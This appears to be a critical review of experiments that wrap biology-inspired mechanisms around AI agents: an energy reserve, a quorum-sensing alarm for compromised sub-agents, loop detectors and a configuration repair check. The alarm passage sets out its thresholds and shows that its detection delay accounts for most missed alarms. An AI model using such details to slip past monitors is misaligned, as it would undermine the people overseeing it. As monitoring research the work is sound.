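The large gap under bursts is weak evidence for the biological design, because the counter had no priorities and no refill. The biological version gained 5 units every 10 steps, or up to 100 units over a 200-step trial. An engineer would compare it with a counter that had the same refill and kept its last tenth for critical work, and that counter might well perform as well. Banu fairly replies that such a counter would be the biological design under another name, but this supports the view that the biology is redundant. No priority rule can guarantee that every critical request is served, since 10 remaining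 units cannot cover 20 requests that use one unit each.

Banu also tested an extra layer meant to save energy in advance, modelled on mTOR, a protein that adjusts a cell's growth to its supplies. When costs rose gradually, the simpler biological design without this layer did better, completing 99.6% of operations compared with 97.9% with it. Both versions served every critical operation.

The alarm test was based on quorum sensing, in which bacteria release a chemical and respond together once enough has built up. Each simulated agent adds a suspicion score to a shared total that halves every five steps, and the alarm sounds when the total passes a threshold. This is one way to require stop signals from several sub-agents instead of one. If N agents each add s per step and the half-life is h steps, the total settles at

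N × s / (1 − 2^(−1/h))

With a half-life of five steps, the total settles at about 7.7 times the amount added per step. Ten healthy agents add an average of 0.15 each per step, so their total settles near 12. If four of the ten are compromised and add an average of 0.80 each, the total settles near 32. The threshold of 23 for ten agents separates the two cases well, but the total takes about nine of the trial's 30 steps to reach it. That delay accounts for nearly all of the missed alarms.

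The baseline was a majority vote, and four compromised agents out of ten will nearly always lose one. A fairer baseline would be a moving average that gives recent scores more weight. Quality-control engineers have used such averages since the 1950s, and the calculation is the same as the bacterial one apart from a constant factor.

The last two rows compare loop detectors. The simple one flags outputs whose embeddings are too similar. The other also measures the model's uncertainty, an idea from the free energy principle, which holds that organisms act to minimise surprise. An agent that repeats itself is probably stuck if it is uncertain and probably finished if it is confident. Measuring uncertainty clearly helped with agents that were settling on an answer, though these results come from only 100 trials. On exact loops, the simple detector was far more accurate overall, but it also raised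 an alarm on 75% of the steps where nothing was wrong. The simple detector did better in every case when the embeddings carried no meaning.

Banu then wrapped some of these mechanisms around a real model, Gemma 4 27B. On a code review task with three runs per version, the wrapper raised token use from 2,149 to 3,468, and the reviews received a perfect score with or without it. A component named after DNA repair did better and found and reversed every corruption that Banu introduced into the agent's configuration. It compares the configuration with a saved copy, as system administrators have done for decades with checksums and backups.

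In *Biological Motifs*, Banu describes a similar limit to the comparison. Biological ideas helped organise code, but evolutionary search for better agent configurations did not beat random changes.

A comparison with biology can be useful even when it suggests something engineers already know how to do. They knew how to reserve capacity for urgent work long before 2026, yet many agents still use their last tokens on whatever request comes next. Reading about AMPK might prompt a developer to add a reserve, but only trials on agents can show whether the reserve works.
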